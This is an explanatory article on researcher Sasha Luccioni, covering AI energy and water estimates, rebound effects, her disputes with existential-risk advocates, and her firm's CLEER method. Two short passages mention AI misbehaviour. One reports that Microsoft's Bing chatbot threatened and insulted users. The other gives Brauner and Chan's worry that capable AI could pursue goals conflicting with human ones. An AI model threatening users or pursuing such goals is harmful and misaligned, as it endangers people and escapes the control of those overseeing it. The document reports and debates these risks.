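On 10 June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Altman did not explain what counted as an average query, or whether the figure included image generation, training or cooling. Luccioni was not impressed. "He could have pulled that out of his ass," she told Taft (2025), in *How Much Energy Does AI Use?*

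Google disclosed more in August. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) put the median text prompt in its Gemini apps at 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory supporting them used 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and data-centre overheads such as cooling used about 0.02 Wh each. A narrower method, which Google used for comparison, gave 0.10 Wh, so a per-prompt figure means little without a list of what it includes.

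Some of the objections to Altman's figure don't apply to Google's, but Google's covers only text prompts, and because it is a median, it doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If a small share of prompts used hundreds of times more energy, the total could be far higher than the median multiplied by the number of prompts.

Still, an ordinary prompt probably uses about this much. The research group Epoch AI independently estimated about 0.3 Wh, using assumptions that ZME Science notes were pessimistic, including long answers and inefficient use of the chips. In Luccioni's tests, a query to SmolLM3-3B, a small model, used almost 13 Wh with reasoning on, more than 50 times Google's median. Although the prompts were different, the gap is a reason not to use her results to estimate what commercial services consume. They are better for comparing models under the same conditions.

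Some writers conclude that people worry too much about their own use of AI. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, David Mytton hoped that Altman's number would end overestimates, but acknowledged that much was missing from it. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares a chatbot answer with the electricity use of a German household, which he puts at 3,000 to 3,500 kWh a year. Such a household uses 0.34 Wh every three or four seconds. Asking a chatbot 50 ordinary questions a day would add about 0.2% to the household's consumption.

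Altman has gone further, arguing that the fair comparison is with the energy a person uses to answer the same question, and that AI has "probably" already caught up by that measure (Fortune, 2026). But such efficiency helps the climate only if AI's answers replace human energy use, and people still eat and heat their homes when they use a chatbot.

The argument that one person's AI use consumes little energy is strong for short text conversations but weaker for reasoning models and image generation. It also does not cover the total energy used by everyone. At Altman's per-query figure, a billion queries use 340,000 kWh, more than three quarters of what BLOOM's GPUs used in training.

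### Why efficiency may not reduce the total

Luccioni, Strubell and Kate Crawford, the author of *The Atlas of AI*, argued in a 2025 paper on rebound effects that low energy use per query and increasingly efficient models can't be relied on to solve the problem. A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, which cancels some or all of the saving. The classic example, which *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) also uses, comes from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient coal engines had increased coal consumption by making coal worth using for more purposes.

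Total energy is the energy per query multiplied by the number of queries. If the energy per query halves, the total falls by a quarter when people make 50% more queries, but rises by half when they make three times as many. AI also has indirect effects, as when a company uses the money AI saves it to produce more goods. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which draws on the paper by Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, attributes much of the problem to market pressure on AI companies to turn efficiency gains into growth.

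The argument shows that efficiency does not guarantee lower emissions. Whether it raises them depends on how strongly demand responds, and some of the growth in AI use would have happened without efficiency gains. To work out how much of the growth efficiency caused, researchers would need to know how many queries companies handle, how much energy those queries use in total, and what drives demand.

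The argument also limits what the AI Energy Score can achieve, since a better-rated model can still use more energy overall if people use it more. This is less of a problem for the advice in *Power Hungry Processing* when the amount of work is fixed. A company with a million documents to sort will save energy by choosing a small specialised model, provided it does not spend the savings on more computing. Such decisions also matter more than personal restraint. Giving up 50 ordinary chatbot questions a day saves about 17 Wh, while a company that puts a general-purpose model behind its search engine makes the choice for everyone who uses it.

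## Public arguments, recognition and a new firm, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, Luccioni also argued publicly about which of AI's harms deserve attention. She disagreed with researchers who worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, her former supervisor.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

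In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Luccioni told Vice that the letter was "essentially misdirection" that drew attention to hypothetical powers of language models and offered a vague and ineffective remedy. She instead wanted laws on where and when people can use such models, and more openness about their training data and capabilities.

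Bengio told reporters that governments and other bodies needed the six months to learn how to audit AI systems and verify that they were safe. He also warned that AI was concentrating power and could destabilise democracy. These worries overlap with Luccioni's, and outside audits would require much of the openness she was asking for. But the two disagreed about whether halting training was a sensible way to get that openness.

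In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio signed again, joined by the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Luccioni's response appeared in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. She called the statement "a misdirection of public attention" that helped companies such as OpenAI avoid questions about consent for data, the legality of their systems and the false information they produce. She also thought it misleading to compare the "very hypothetical" risk of extinction from AI with climate change and pandemics, which were already affecting millions of people.

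The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a hypothetical risk can still deserve a great deal of effort if it is likely enough or bad enough. The statement does not mention climate change, but it does mention nuclear war, which governments work to prevent although none is under way. Luccioni herself had spent two years on a website meant to make people care about floods that had not happened yet. Her objection is stronger if it is about evidence. Climate projections rest on measured trends and well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable method for estimating the probability that AI causes extinction.

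She also posted charts showing that Google's electricity-related emissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, and wondered whether language models were the reason. Bard, a chatbot that Vice gave as an example, cannot explain the rise because Google released it in 2023.

### Whether one concern crowds out the other

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* that August, Brauner and Chan (2023) replied to critics of the statement. Both had helped write the statement and collect signatures for it. They pointed out that most signatories were academics who did not work for AI companies. Luccioni's account of corporate motives may explain why some chief executives signed, but it does not explain why Bengio did or bear on whether the risk is real.

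Brauner and Chan mainly argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. For example, a health system wanted to allocate care by need, but its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need and discriminated against Black patients because less money had been spent on them. They fear that the same kind of failure in a far more capable system could be catastrophic. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which they illustrate with Microsoft's rushed release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users.

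They propose independent audits, public oversight of large amounts of computing power, human oversight of critical decisions, and more funding for research on safety and social effects. Oversight of computing power would probably also help Luccioni's research, since electricity use depends largely on the amount of computing.

The argument works better for bias than for energy. A model that does exactly what its developers intended still uses electricity, so fixing the first cause would not reduce AI's emissions. Only the second cause, competition without accountability, applies to them.

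Early evidence was mixed on whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, three of the four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction statement, though interest in present harms does not seem to have declined generally. The disagreement would matter much less if the two sides agreed on how likely a catastrophe is.

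### Two TED talks and a paper on agents

Luccioni took her argument to a wider audience at TED in October 2023. She opened with a story about a stranger who emailed to tell her that her work was going to end humanity (GoTranscript, *AI Researcher Discusses Current Impacts and Future Directions for Sustainable AI*, 2024). In *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think* (2023), Luccioni argues that people should focus on what AI is already doing: emitting carbon, infringing copyright and spreading biased information. She proposes regulation that would make AI more inclusive and transparent.

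She had measured two of these harms herself, carbon emissions in the BLOOM study and bias in her work on image generators, which makes the talk persuasive about the harms it describes. But measuring those harms does not show that other risks are small.

The talk passed a million views in January 2024. A second talk, about how to do AI better, came out in October 2025, according to Luccioni's website.

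Her views came closer to those of safety researchers on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Luccioni and two colleagues rank systems by how much control people give them. The lowest level is a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next, and the highest is one that writes and runs new code on its own. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that nobody should build systems at the highest level.

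Brauner and Chan had also warned of economic pressure to give AI systems more autonomy, but their worst case involves AI that outperforms people and pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Mitchell, Luccioni and their colleagues don't need to assume this, because an agent that makes ordinary mistakes can do serious damage if nobody is in a position to stop it. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is far-fetched can therefore still accept their conclusion.

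Luccioni was still criticizing companies in August 2026, when she spoke at a summit in Hawaii. In Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026), she says that "the real danger is the lack of corporate accountability". She was talking about art and music made with AI, which she described as a remix of human work taken from the web without permission or pay. The remark is consistent with her 2023 position, but it is not a new statement about extinction risk.

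### Recognition

*MIT Technology Review* included Luccioni in its Innovators Under 35 in 2023, and *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024. Booth's profile of her for the *TIME* list cites CodeCarbon, the BLOOM study and the energy rating she was then developing. It compares BLOOM's emissions of just over 50 tonnes to about 80 return flights between London and New York, which holds only if each flight is counted as one passenger's share. It also describes the 50 tonnes as the model's life-cycle emissions, although the total excludes emissions from running the finished model.

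Luccioni also lists her inclusion in the BBC's 100 Women of 2024 and in *Business Insider*'s AI Power List, where she appeared for the second year running in January 2026.

### The Sustainable AI Group

Luccioni co-founded the Sustainable AI Group with Boris Gamazaychikov, its chief executive. He had been an environmental engineer for the US government and later head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*. The two had already worked together on the AI Energy Score and on the 2025 paper about misinformation and missing disclosures. They had also published a list of questions for companies to ask when buying AI, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*.

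The firm first works out where a client uses AI and estimates the environmental impact, then helps the client track it (Latitude Media, *Can enterprise AI customers influence Big Tech's energy strategy?*). It also tests alternatives. In *This leading researcher wants to make the AI boom more sustainable*, Hemmadi (2026) gives the example of a client that wants to know the carbon footprint of its software for transcribing meetings. The firm could run several open models on recordings of different lengths and compare cost and accuracy.

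Much of the advice follows from Luccioni's earlier research. She told Hemmadi that a brand sorting website comments by sentiment does not need a frontier model, one of the most advanced available. A small open model on the brand's own hardware would cost almost nothing to use and need much less energy. She had found a large energy gap of this kind when she compared 88 models in 2023.

At launch, the firm's clients included Mila, where Luccioni had been a postdoctoral researcher, and others in technology, finance and media. The founders chose Montréal because they could serve American and European clients from a place that supports sustainability research. Luccioni told BetaKit that launching such a firm in the United States would be difficult at the time. BetaKit also noted the US government's hostility to corporate environmental and social programmes.

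BetaKit's article also shows that weak figures persist. It repeats the claim that a ChatGPT question can use ten times as much electricity as a Google search, this time citing the International Energy Agency. A year earlier, Luccioni and Gamazaychikov had traced that comparison to an offhand remark.

### What researchers count, and what they leave out

A week before the launch, Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *From Cradle to Cloud*, reviewed the research on AI's environmental footprint. They divided the life of an AI system into eight stages, from making the hardware to disposing of it, and recorded which stages each study covered and how. Researchers increasingly use the term "life cycle", but some include only training and inference while others add data collection, buildings and embodied emissions, so two "life-cycle" totals may not be comparable.

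Most studies report CO2-equivalent, often estimated from rough proxies. Few look closely at water use or the materials in the hardware. These omissions matter because a choice that reduces one impact can worsen another. For example, Luccioni told Goldman that evaporative cooling uses up water, while systems that recirculate water need more energy to keep it cool.

Figures for AI's water use, including those Luccioni has cited in public, are not much use without their model, date and scope. In Hawaii she cited a study that found 20 to 50 chatbot questions use half a litre of water, or 10 to 25 millilitres each. This matches a 2023 estimate for GPT-3, an older model, that included water used to generate the electricity. Google's 2025 study put its median Gemini text prompt at 0.26 millilitres, roughly 40 to 100 times less, but counted only the water its data centres consumed.

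She also said there that a single data centre can emit up to 4 million tons of CO2 a year. A data centre running on gas power that emits 640 grams of CO2 per kWh would have to draw about 700 megawatts constantly to emit that much. The figure is plausible for one of the largest gas-powered sites but not for an ordinary data centre.

In Hawaii, Luccioni said of AI's global impact, "We just don't know." BetaKit cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that data centres will use 3% to 4% of the world's electricity by the end of the decade, but data centres also do a great deal of computing unrelated to AI.

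### Estimating closed models

On 29 September 2026 the firm released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of models that outsiders cannot measure. The researchers ran more than 20 open models in over 2,400 tests, varying the hardware and the number of requests it handled at once. They then matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was most similar, and used those models' power measurements to estimate a range for the closed one. Because Google's Gemini models run on Google's own chips, the researchers instead based their Gemini estimates on the energy figure Google had published.

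The Sustainable AI Group reports these differences:

| Comparison | Difference in estimated energy |
|---|---|
| Different models, same task | More than 30-fold |
| Typical agent session and typical chat session, same model | 27-fold |
| Heavy agent session and typical chat session, same model | More than 100-fold |
| Higher-capability models and lightweight models, on average | Nearly 4-fold |

The difference in electricity use between agents and chatbots probably matters most for companies. Asking a chatbot a few questions uses little electricity, but an employee who leaves coding agents running all day may use far more. Agents also do more work per session, so their higher use isn't necessarily wasteful.

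In about four in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the lower estimated energy use. The firm presents the exceptions as a warning against relying on price, but price is still a fairly good guide, and every customer already knows the price.

The firm also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, and concluded that frontier models are not necessarily becoming more efficient. But CLEER's dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so the result concerns energy per token. It does not account for newer models that solve a problem in fewer tokens, or solve one that older models could not. Efficiency per completed task could have improved a lot.

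The absolute figures are less certain than the comparisons. Two models that appear to perform alike can run on different hardware or share it among different numbers of users. To estimate emissions, the Sustainable AI Group's dashboard assumes by default that the electricity comes from gas generators at the data centre, which emit 640 grams per kWh. The French grid that powered BLOOM's training emitted 57 grams per kWh, so the default estimate is about 11 times higher for the same electricity. Users can change this setting, and anyone quoting the results should say which setting they used.

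Only the developers have the data that could settle how accurate CLEER is. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News (*Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?*, 2026) that he hopes any company that thinks the estimates are badly wrong will "prove it with some actual data". The challenge is clever because developers have a reason to publish if their models do better than CLEER suggests, though those whose models do worse have a reason to keep quiet.

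### Pressure from customers, and a commercial interest

Luccioni told Goldman that she increasingly thinks what customers choose to buy may do more to change the AI industry than criticism alone. In an interview with Trellis, she suggested that customers play developers off against each other. If OpenAI cannot say how much energy its models use, perhaps Anthropic or Google can. Companies afraid to ask alone could ask together.

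Most customers cannot choose the chip or data centre that runs their model, but they can decide which contract terms to accept. Gamazaychikov told Latitude Media that they should put environmental questions into calls for bids and contracts, and require providers to disclose any use of off-grid data centres, especially gas-powered ones. As a precedent, he cited the wave of corporate climate targets in the early 2020s, when large buyers pushed thousands of suppliers to set their own.

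That precedent is mixed, because Hemmadi notes that many technology companies have since backtracked on their commitments. Customers have also shown little sign of caring so far, judging by how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to models with no environmental disclosure. Customer pressure is most likely to work where several models are good enough for the job, because a company that needs one particular model has little bargaining power.

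The firm gives Luccioni a commercial interest in the subject, because it earns money when companies worry about AI's footprint and cannot measure it themselves. CLEER's data is free for non-commercial use, but companies that want detailed figures for their emissions accounts have to contact the firm. The firm also plans to market itself as a trusted third party between AI developers and their customers. It developed CLEER with companies including the online marketplace Etsy.

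Most of the research she is known for predates the firm, so this interest cannot have shaped it. Her previous employer had an interest too, since advice to use small open models benefits a company that hosts them. Letting outsiders check the work is the best safeguard, and the firm has published a technical report and data for CLEER. Its studies for clients are harder to judge because it will publish them only with the client's approval, and a company with embarrassing results has little reason to approve.
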